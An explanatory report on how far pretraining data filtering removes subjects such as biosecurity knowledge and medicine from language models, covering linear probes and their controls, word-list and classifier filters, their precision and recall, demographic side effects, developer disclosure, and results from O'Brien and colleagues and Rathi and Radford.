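# How far pretraining data filtering removes concepts from a model's internal representations

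## What would it mean for a model to lack a concept?

Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen material from a corpus before a developer first trains an AI model on it. The material can be a subject, such as virology or medicine, a kind of writing, such as abuse, or, for biology models, a class of gene sequences. Developers filter mostly for safety. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that if a model cannot learn a dangerous subject during pretraining, an attacker will find it much harder to draw it out later. The usual alternative is to train on everything, then train the model further to refuse dangerous requests or forget the dangerous material.

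The forget domain is the category the developer wants to keep out of the model, and the retain domain is everything the model should still learn. If the forget domain is medicine, the retain domain includes law and cooking but also biology, and most of the difficulty is in separating medicine from biology. To judge what a filter did, researchers compare the filtered model with an unfiltered baseline, a model of the same size and training recipe trained on the whole corpus. They must also choose what to compare, because having a concept can mean several things, and the tests for them do not always agree.

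### From text to weights

A language model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights, often billions of them. They start out random. During pretraining the developer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs the text through the model, which outputs at each position a probability for every token that could come next. The penalty at that position, the loss, depends on the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed:

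loss = −ln p(next token | the tokens before it)

If the model gave "fever" a probability of 0.01 and the next word is "fever", the loss is 4.6. If it had given 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. The training program calculates which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next stretch of text. The trained model contains weights adjusted using the documents, not the documents themselves, though it can come to reproduce some passages almost word for word.

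Each layer of a model computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text and passes it to the next layer. This vector is called an activation or representation. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* divides the model at such a vector into the layers below, which turn the text into the vector, and the layers above, which turn the vector into probabilities for the next token. The weights stay the same for every input, while the activations are computed anew for each text. So if a model has a concept of fever, it must lie in how the weights make the activations for texts about fever differ from those for other texts, and in how the later layers use that difference.

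Harding also points out that "representation" has two senses. In machine learning, any activation counts as a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science usually require that the activations carry information about a property, that the system use that information for its task, and that the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Studies of filtering mostly use the machine learning sense, so whether a model uses the information has to be tested separately.

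Filtering takes place before training begins. Document filtering drops every document that a word list or classifier flags, while token filtering keeps the document and acts only on the flagged words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested two versions of token filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. In one, the flagged words stay in the model's input, but the model gets no training signal for predicting them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces the words in the input. The difference matters for representations because a word left in the input still helps the model predict the words around it, so the model may learn something about that word.

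Unlike filtering, unlearning acts on a model that already has the knowledge. Let D be the corpus, F the part to remove and A the training procedure. The unfiltered baseline is then A(D), and the filtered model is A(D without F). Unlearning starts from A(D) and adjusts its weights to approximate A(D without F) without a second pretraining run. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) and *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) both define the aim in roughly these terms. A model that has never seen F is therefore the retrained reference for unlearning. Because F is a set of documents rather than the whole subject they cover, such a model may still have some grasp of the forget domain, and unlearning with this aim is not meant to remove it.

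### Reading an activation with a linear probe

To look for a subject inside a model, researchers most often fit a linear probe. They freeze the model, run labelled texts through it ("medical", "not medical"), collect the activations at one layer, and train a very simple classifier on them. The classifier multiplies each coordinate h of the activation by a weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability with the logistic function:

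z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

p(medical) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

They then score the probe on texts that it has not seen. If it does well, the distinction is decodable.

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose fitting produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1.

| Text | Activation (h₁, h₂) | z | p(medical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fever broke overnight | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
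| The court adjourned at noon | (0.5, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |
| The virus wiped the hard drive | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies the fever and court examples correctly but misclassifies the computer virus as medical. It classifies every point on one side of the line 2h₁ − h₂ = 1 as medical.

A linear probe may fail to detect information that a model does encode, because the probe can only separate classes with a straight boundary. For example, if medical texts sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and other texts at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no linear probe classifies all four points correctly, although the product of the two coordinates separates them perfectly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, lists concluding from low accuracy that a property is not encoded as an inappropriate use of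 probing.

A successful probe also needs careful interpretation, because the model may not use the information that the probe detects. Suppose that no later layer in the example uses h₁. Two texts at (2, 1) and (0.5, 1) then lead to the same predictions, yet the probe gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes experiments on models whose training data made a property useless for their task. Probes could still detect the property in some of those models.

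To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can subtract from an activation its component along the probe's direction, which in the example turns (2, 1) into (0.8, 1.6). Every text then gets the same z of −1, so the probe can no longer tell texts apart. If the model's outputs also change, the direction probably contributed to them. If they don't change, the model may still be using a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues caution.

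Researchers need controls to interpret a probe's score, because finding information about a concept in a model's activations is little evidence that the model has the concept. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the activations of language models at the time contained as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Similarly, a filtered model's activations for a sentence about diabetes still reflect the words of that sentence, and a strong enough classifier could work out from the words alone that the subject is medical.

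Control labels measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap (which they call selectivity) of 26 points. A small neural network used as the probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. The network did slightly better on the real labels, but its score is much weaker evidence about the model under study. For much the same reason, a probe can appear to find a category when it has only learned to recognise words, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues about grammatical categories. A probe for medicine could learn from its own training labels that "insulin" is a medical word.

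Control models measure how much a probe can recover from the architecture without training. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a linear probe can read almost any reasonably smooth property from a random, untrained network with enough coordinates. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared probes on a trained network that proposes drug molecules with probes on an untrained copy. For drug-likeness, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained copy. Without the second score, a reader might have attributed the first to training.

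A filtered model must therefore be compared with both an unfiltered baseline, as the upper reference point, and an untrained network, as the lower one. Suppose a probe for medicine scores 0.95 on the baseline, 0.92 on the filtered model and 0.90 on the untrained network. Training on the full corpus added only 0.05 to the untrained network's score, and filtering removed 0.03 of that gain. Comparing the filtered model with the baseline alone would make the filter's effect look negligible, because the filtered model keeps 97% of the baseline's score.

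### Four tests of absence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts describes one view that treats a concept as an ability. On this view, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. People who have one of these abilities usually have the other, but a language model can have one without the other, and research on filtering has ended up with four different tests.

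Recall is the simplest test. Researchers ask the model questions about the forget domain, without help, and check whether it can state the facts. If it does no better than chance, the knowledge does not reach the output, though it may still be present inside the model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which the right answer is either A or B. The model always scores A at 0, and it scores B at −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. Because A always scores higher, the model never answers B, even though B's score shows which answer is right.

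A distinction is decodable if a linear probe, with proper controls, can still read it from the model's activations. This corresponds roughly to being able to tell cats from non-cats, except that the probe tells them apart and the model might not.

To test use in context, researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt and ask the question again. Of the four, this seems the weakest evidence that a concept survived the filter, since general reading skill may be enough to find the answer in the passage. It still matters a good deal for safety, because a model with a search tool can retrieve such a passage itself.

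Relearning cost is the amount of training on the forget domain that a model needs to match the unfiltered baseline. If the concept is absent, the model should need as much training as one that was never trained on the subject. For an unlearned model, the retrained reference provides that comparison. A comparison is harder to find for a filtered model, because it is itself supposed to be the model that was never trained on the subject, so researchers can only measure how much training it needs. Needing little training does not prove that the filter missed material on the subject, since a model trained on biology should learn medicine faster than one trained only on law.

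Whether a model "has" a concept is partly a matter of definition, so anyone claiming that filtering removed a concept should specify the test they used. A model trained without medical text might produce fluent nonsense when asked which hormone people with type 1 diabetes inject. By recall, it lacks the concept. Yet a linear probe on the same model can easily separate sentences about illness from sentences about contracts, so by decodability something is present. Rathi and Radford found this combination in their filtered models. They suggest that the probe may be distinguishing unfamiliar words from familiar ones, which requires no medical knowledge. Consistent with this, their probes had more trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. The model may also answer the question correctly if the prompt includes a paragraph about insulin, because it can work with facts it lacks once they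 are supplied. O'Brien and colleagues saw this happen with models whose training data had been filtered to remove text related to biological threats, though the same models were slow to relearn the subject.

### Why removing the examples can leave the information

Some medical text will slip past any classifier. Even a perfect filter would leave text that is correlated with the text it removed, and next-token prediction rewards whatever helps to predict the retained text. A recipe site that never explains diabetes still uses "diabetic" next to "sugar-free", and a model will predict recipes better if its activations connect the two. Similarly, a model can learn to connect coughing with death from novels in which characters cough and then die. Such text is indirect evidence, meaning retained data from which a model can learn something about the removed category even though the data aren't examples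 of it.

Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish observed information, which appears explicitly in the training data, from latent information, which a model can derive from that data. If the data include the fact that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and elsewhere that Susan lives in Philadelphia, it can reasonably be inferred that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, even though no document contains that fact. Deleting documents directly affects only observed information. Nobody can guarantee its effect on latent information, which is why Cooper and colleagues put quotation marks around "gold standard" when they write about retraining without the unwanted data.

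Filtering with a classifier is also difficult because the classifier flags text about the forget domain, while the developer wants to remove text that makes the model better at that domain. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this difference. For example, some passages improve a model's performance on medicine without containing any medical content.

Filtering more broadly helps only up to a point. Cooper and colleagues consider a developer who wants an image model without Spiderman. Deleting the copyrighted pictures leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also remove far more than the developer intended. A similarly broad filter for medicine would remove the recipes and novels, and eventually the biology textbooks, which belong to the retain domain.

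## How much of a category does a filter take out of the data?

To filter out a subject, a developer first needs examples of it. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of their models. They started with 24,453 biology papers that the makers of a public biosecurity test had selected as material for models to forget, and 66,360 papers on general biology to keep. The corpus they had to filter was far larger and more varied, with 410 million English web documents (about 500 billion tokens) for the main stage of pretraining and 89 million documents (about 50 billion tokens) for a shorter final stage called annealing. The annealing data had a higher share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions with answers.

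### A word list, then a classifier

The first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline only looks up words, which takes little enough compute to do for every document. To make the word list, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the forget-domain papers and then confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if forget-domain papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers. This left 6,178 terms, including some quite ordinary ones such as "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "vertebrate cells".

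The list flagged documents containing at least two of these terms, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the annealing documents (about 8 million). The rest went straight into the training data.

In the second stage, a classifier scores the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues built it from ModernBERT-Large, a language model small enough to run on tens of millions of documents. A classifier trained only on scientific papers might have trouble with other kinds of text, so they also trained it on web pages that a larger model had labelled, and on copies of the papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier estimates the probability that each chunk of a document belongs to the forget domain. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the pipeline drops the whole document.

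The amount removed depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. With a threshold of 0.0105, a probability of just over 1% for a single chunk is enough to drop a document, and the two stages together removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, about half of those the list had flagged. With a threshold of 0.5, they removed 2.02% of the annealing documents and 0.94% of the pretraining documents. Dropping everything the list flags, without using the classifier, removes nine times as much of the pretraining data as the 0.5 threshold does. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the pretraining data in their main experiments because they preferred removing too much to missing something. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports the same choice for text about AI, where the word list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and describes such a blunt method as probably unsuitable for production models.

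Some of what O'Brien and colleagues removed has little to do with biology. In small random samples of documents that both filter stages flagged, they found a news story about oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, an article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code.

### Precision, recall and what stays behind

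Recall is the share of the forget domain that a filter removes. Precision is the share of the removed text that really belongs to the forget domain:

recall = forget-domain text removed / all forget-domain text

precision = forget-domain text removed / all text removed

Suppose a corpus has 500 billion tokens and 0.5% of them, or 2.5 billion, belong to the forget domain. A filter with 95% recall removes 2.375 billion of these and leaves 125 million, the equivalent of 1,250 books of 100,000 tokens each. If the filter's precision is 50%, it also removes 2.375 billion tokens of other text, which is less than half a percent of the retain domain.

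| Recall | Forget-domain tokens removed | Forget-domain tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 billion | 500 million |
| 95% | 2.375 billion | 125 million |
| 98% | 2.45 billion | 50 million |
| 99.9% | 2.4975 billion | 2.5 million |

A filter with 95% recall reduces the subject's share of the text twentyfold, from 0.5% to about 0.025%, but the remaining corpus still contains many books' worth of text about it.

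On labelled test documents, O'Brien and colleagues' word list had a recall of about 98%. Its precision was 58% on one test set and 44% on another that also included web pages. These figures are hard to apply to the corpus itself, because more than a third of the test documents belonged to the forget domain, and precision falls when a domain is rarer. If 0.5% of the web documents belonged to the domain, a list that flags 8.42% of web documents could not have a precision above 6%. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' errors on the real corpus, which would have required labelling a great many documents. They infer that recall was high enough from the filtered models' poor answers to questions about the subject.

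Recall is much harder to check than precision. To estimate precision, an auditor can read a sample of what the filter flagged. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited a classifier of harmful text this way. Of 975 documents the classifier had rated severe, a second round of labelling confirmed only 2.7% and found 61% to be benign. Typical mistakes were source code, domain registration records and safety data sheets. To estimate recall, an auditor has to search the documents the filter kept, where missed ones are rare. In the example above, if documents are of similar length, a random sample of 10,000 kept documents would include only two or three on the subject. The audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* sampled only flagged documents, so it gives no estimate of what the classifier missed.

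A second check can at least show that a filter missed something. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image models, used training sets that one labeller had rated 0% unsafe. In a check of 7.85 million images admitted to one of these sets, a majority vote classed 1.0% of them, about 78,500, as unsafe.

### Labelling single tokens

The token filtering that Rathi and Radford tested on medicine needs a label for every token. Labelled documents are easy to come by, but labelled tokens are not, so Rathi and Radford took their labels from inside another language model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands (about 16,000 in this case). Single features often respond to one recognisable kind of text, such as references to health or research data about a particular drug. The labelling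 has three steps:

1. One language model writes a short description of what each feature responds to, and another sorts the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, Rathi and Radford had 600 medical ones.
2. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it very strongly, at least four standard deviations above their average.
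3. A token next to a medical token also counts as medical if at least one of the features is active on it. This step repeats until no more labels change.

Because of the third step, the label can spread from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

Running Gemma and the autoencoder over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and trained a classifier that needs less compute to reproduce the labels (distillation). The classifier is a linear probe fitted to 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical. It works on the activations of two small language models, one trained to read left to right and the other right to left, because words on either side of "virus" can show whether the text is about illness or computers.

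They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the two error measures and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The final token classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text. On the same test, ModernBERT-large, which O'Brien and colleagues had used for documents, reached 0.812, and even a pair of models with 61 million parameters each, together less than a third of its size, reached 0.880. A classifier for whole documents, trained on labels from Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.941. This higher score does not show that document filtering leaves less medicine in the data, because a document correctly classified as non-medical may still contain a few medical sentences.

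If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.894 means that about one medical token in ten stays in the corpus. This F1 measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which also contain mistakes.

### What labelling errors cost

To find out how much such mistakes matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, used the altered labels to filter the corpus, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters. They then calculated how much less compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to reach the same loss on medical text. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but mattered less when it was already high. The lowest error rate they tested was 11%, because their best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels that often. Added errors had the most effect near that rate, so a more accurate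 classifier might still improve the filter a good deal.

Random flips spread the errors evenly over medicine, whereas a real classifier may miss one branch almost entirely. If the classifier missed dentistry, for example, a model could learn dentistry quite well while its average loss on medical text barely changed. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training that suppresses medical knowledge, lists missed subdomains as a question its experiments leave open.

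A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold, which raises recall but also removes more text wrongly. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. With large enough models, the more aggressive filters came closer to the goal of high loss on medical text and low loss on everything else. They think this is because such a filter removes nearly all of the forget domain but only part of the retain domain, and a large model can learn the retain domain from what is left. The aggressive filters also made the models somewhat worse in general.

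Token classifiers also worked well with crude labels. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its sentence or document, the resulting filters were only slightly worse. In another test, they trained a large classifier on labels produced by a small, weak one. The large classifier did better than the small one at classifying tokens but worse at classifying documents. Other researchers accept that some labels will be missing and use gradient masking to direct what the model learns into parts that developers can later remove.

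### Whose text disappears

Google researchers built the web corpus C4 for the language model T5, deleting pages that contained any word on a list of obscene terms. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues carried out the best-known early audit of a filtered corpus on C4. They found that the filtering was associated with a loss of terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination, according to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026). The audit was easier because C4 was available in both filtered and unfiltered versions.

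Stranisci and Hardmeier ran a wider test of the same kind. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for the names of people listed in the database Wikidata, which also gave them each person's gender and origin. Then they applied seven filters and counted how many mentions each one removed. Three of the seven show the pattern ("post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans):

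| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscene words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers affected mentions of women the most. Among the mentions of Western women that they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered samples. The quality filters, which keep documents that resemble Wikipedia or popular web pages, removed more mentions of men. The test covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it may miss effects on text about everyone else.

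The filters also differed in what they flagged as toxic. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged, although developers have used both to clean well-known corpora. How much toxic text a filter removes therefore depends on the definition of toxic. Quality filters are a poor substitute for filters that target harmful text. The quality filter based on Wikipedia discarded 15% of the sentences but kept over 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

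A word list can also remove harmless text while missing harmful text. C4's list removed harmless text, yet *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), an audit of the web corpora Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, describes all three as often containing harmful content. The audit separates harmful pages into "topical" and "toxic" by intent, which a word list cannot detect.

### Topic and influence

The amount of text a filter misses may matter less than what a model can learn from that text. In 2019, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 on English documents, some of which contained short passages of French, such as an English speaker adding "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" to a sentence. Rathi and Radford (Radford was also the lead author on GPT-2) recall that these passages were enough for the model to show basic French when prompted.

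A filter that judges whole documents would have classed such a page as English and kept it. The French in it may also have been unusually easy to learn from, because the surrounding English gives clues to its meaning. French also shares much of its vocabulary with English, so a model probably could not learn as much about virology from equally short remnants. The example shows that a small remnant can matter, but it doesn't help identify which ones do.

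Researchers try to answer that question with data attribution, which estimates how each piece of training text affects a particular ability. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested it on biosecurity knowledge in *Bergson*, which presents a software library for such estimates. They took one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models and trained it further on 130 million tokens, most of them from the forget domain. They then used a method called MAGIC, which works backwards through every training step, to calculate how slightly changing each token's weight would have changed the model's loss on biosecurity questions. Finally, they repeated the training without the 10% of tokens that had helped most, and again without a random 10%.

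Removing the influential tokens raised the loss by 0.062, while removing random ones raised it by 0.003. The larger increase is still modest, lowering the probability that the model typically assigns to the right answer by about 6%. But most of the text was on the same subject, so a topic filter would have treated most of it alike, even though some tokens contributed far more than others. The test doesn't show that influential text often lies outside the forget domain, which would be a more serious problem for a topic filter. It also covers a short period of further training, and influence may be distributed differently over a full pretraining run.

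The main reason to filter by topic rather than by influence is that accurate influence estimates take a lot of computation. Quirke and colleagues compared predicted effects with what happened in 400 retrained copies of a small model. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects, but MAGIC requires going back through the whole training run. Three methods that use less computation had correlations between 0.18 and 0.39. A topic classifier doesn't require a trained model to analyse, so it can run before training starts. Rathi and Radford argue from their own results that topic is a good stand-in for influence at scale.

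### What developers disclose

Nearly all these figures come from researchers who built filters to study them. The companies behind the most widely used models publish much less. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but that none gave precise details of what they had filtered, how they had filtered it, how much they had removed or how they had checked the result. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had shared more about their filters when bias in training data was a prominent research topic, while later reports mostly contained general statements. For ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a strategy for filtering harmful text.

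OpenAI made one of the more specific disclosures about the open-weight model it released in August 2025, in that it at least identified a forget domain. According to the model card, as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI reused filters it had developed for GPT-4o to filter the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, which she attributed to competition and copyright worries.

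Later documents from the largest developers are no more detailed. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists pornographic content, violent content and material that violates child abuse laws as filtering targets, but gives no figures. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, from June 2026, mentions "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on data filtering, which names only one purpose, reducing personal information. It also attributes part of the model's better alignment to changes in the composition of the pretraining data, but doesn't describe those changes.

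European law has added another kind of document, a public summary of training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text corpus at more than 10 trillion tokens, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Its section on illegal content lists measures that OpenAI may use, including keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching (which recognises copies of known files). The summary does not give error rates or the share of data removed. Virology papers are legal, so that section would not cover a filter for dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, and Google (2026) has published a summary for Gemini.

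A developer's statement that it filtered for harmful content can mean several things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses that phrase, but the steps it describes remove duplicates, personal data, and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material. The developers plan to add detection tailored to individual harms for later models. A reader who saw only the general statement might have assumed that they had already filtered out dangerous science.

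Outsiders can inspect an open corpus themselves. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), for instance, describes indexing FineWeb so that people can search it for problematic content. With a closed corpus, outsiders can't read what the filter kept or removed, and they have no unfiltered baseline to compare the model with. Some secrecy has a safety reason, since a collection of everything that a biosecurity filter removed would be useful to people seeking to do harm. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld their filtered pretraining data as a precaution. Publishing error rates and the share of the corpus removed would reveal much less. Without those figures, an outsider who finds that a commercial model answers virology questions badly can't tell whether the developer filtered the data or trained the finished model to hold back.

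## What does a language model no longer know after filtering?

Anyone who trains a model can separate the effect of its data from the effect of later safety training by training the same model twice, with and without the forget domain, and testing both copies before doing anything else to them. Biderman told Fortune that academic and nonprofit groups can seldom afford this. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered the pretraining runs for O'Brien and colleagues' results.

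### Biosecurity questions

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, first web text and then annealing data. One run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors. Almost a third of the annealing data was academic text, so that the baseline would have enough biology knowledge for filtering to remove. They repeated some text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

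The strong filter dropped every document that the word list flagged, in both pretraining and annealing. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in annealing it dropped a flagged document only if the classifier also flagged it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option questions. Experts wrote the questions to cover subjects close to biological weapons, such as virology and the viruses used to carry genes into cells, without including anything dangerous in itself. Random guessing gets 25% right.

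| Questions | Baseline | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| The 405 easiest to guess | 73.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| 1,076 asked without showing the options | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |

On the full test, both filtered models lost more than 11 points but stayed well above chance. O'Brien and colleagues tried to find out how much of the remaining score reflected knowledge, and the other rows show their results.

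### How much of the score is guesswork?

Always choosing the longest option answers 46% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly. To find the questions that are easy to guess, O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger language models the options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice chance. O'Brien and colleagues set aside the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly.

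The other 868 questions still leave some room for guesswork. Subtracting the 405 from the three models' totals shows that they got 27%, 29% and 34% of the remaining questions right without seeing them. The filtered models did see the questions and got 34% and 35%. Their margin over chance is therefore weak evidence that they retained anything about the forget domain. (The three larger models had learned biology, so they may have used some of it to rule out implausible options.)

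In a second check, O'Brien and colleagues did not show the options at all. They gave the model the question, calculated how probable it found each of the four answers as a continuation, and counted the most probable one as its choice. Since a long answer has more tokens to get wrong, they averaged over the n tokens of the answer:

score = (ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token n)) / n

This cloze test prevents the model from comparing the answer options with each other. It doesn't work for some questions, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, so the test leaves out 197 of them. With 1,076 questions, the standard error of random guessing is about 1.3 points. The filtered models scored 26.8% and 24.4%, both within two standard errors of 25%, so the test can't distinguish them from guessing. But the baseline scored only 36.3%, so the filters had only about 11 points above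 chance to remove.

Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the filtered model's lower scores, even though the filter could have removed practice questions along with the biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained the baseline and the weakly filtered model further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after using the word list to remove those on the forget domain. On the 868 harder questions, the baseline rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model from 33.9% to 35.8%, so the gap stayed at almost ten percentage points. Putting 16 solved questions in the prompt didn't close the gap either.

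The strong filter removed nearly twice as many annealing documents as the weak one, yet the two models scored about the same. A model whose data was filtered with the help of the classifier in both stages scored similarly, at 35.3% on the 868 questions and 25.7% on the cloze test. The documents that the word list flagged but the classifier let through apparently taught the models little of the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests.

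### Medicine, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters

Rathi and Radford removed medicine rather than a dangerous subject because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They chose it because even their largest models had done poorly on medical tests in early experiments with ordinary web text, which would have left too little knowledge to remove. At each size, they trained an unfiltered baseline, a document-filtered model and two token-filtered models. One token-filtered model used loss masking, which leaves the medical words in the input, and the other used removal, which replaces them with a placeholder.

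The definition of medicine used for filtering covers symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology. It leaves out psychology, public health, pregnancy and wellness, so the filtered models' training data could still include text on these subjects.

Rathi and Radford then gave the largest models some general practice with multiple-choice questions and tested them on two sets of medical questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one in the style of the US licensing exam. The filtered models scored around chance on both, whether Rathi and Radford asked for a letter or compared the probabilities of the answers. On the US questions, and on the medical part of a broader test, the token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one. The smaller models could not be compared this way because even their unfiltered versions were too weak at such questions.

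Exams only test whether a model picks the right option. To test what the models would write, Rathi and Radford trained the largest ones as chatbots, asked them health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. The token-filtered models did worse, but it is uncertain by how much because the paper gives two sets of figures. According to the main text, their answers were ten times less correct than the baseline's and four times less coherent and relevant. The chart caption gives "up to" 20 times for correctness and three times for the other two. The two kinds of token filtering might account for both 10 and 20, but a maximum of three is inconsistent with four. In both sets of figures, correctness fell much further than coherence, and document filtering had a smaller effect.

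The answers are more informative than the grades. One question was how adults usually get botulism, a form of poisoning by a bacterial toxin. The baseline named contaminated food and the right bacterium. The document-filtered model also wrote about food, but blamed salmonella and a toxin from fungi. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the model trained with removal described it as the result of cell division.

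Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models wrote about temperatures, saying for example that a cold occurs below 40°F. Their training data still contained plenty of text that used "cold" to mean low temperature. Asked about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, the model trained with removal gave advice on approaching therapy with empathy. That answer may have come from psychology text, which the filter deliberately kept.

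These models write grammatical sentences and often sound like a health website. They can also use medical words when the question contains them, but almost always wrongly.

### Compute slowdown

Accuracy near chance can't distinguish a model that knows almost nothing from one that knows slightly more. Rathi and Radford therefore also measured the loss on medical text and converted it into a quantity of compute, meaning the number of calculations spent on training. The method has four steps:

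1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their medical loss against the compute that went into them.
2. Train a filtered model with compute C_f and measure its medical loss.
3. Find the point on the unfiltered curve with the same loss, and read off the compute C_b.
4. Divide: slowdown = C_f / C_b.

For the largest models tested, the compute slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. An unfiltered model could have reached the same medical loss as the token-removal model with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

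Training text in this series grows in proportion to model size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. One-thirtieth of the compute therefore corresponds to a model about 5.5 times smaller. By this estimate, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with document filtering predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With token removal, the equivalent is an unfiltered model with about 22 million. The smallest model in the series has 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve below the range of models used to draw it, and is best read as an order of magnitude.

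Loss falls very slowly as compute rises, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to an enormous ratio of compute. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore does not mean that the model knows 7,000 times less.

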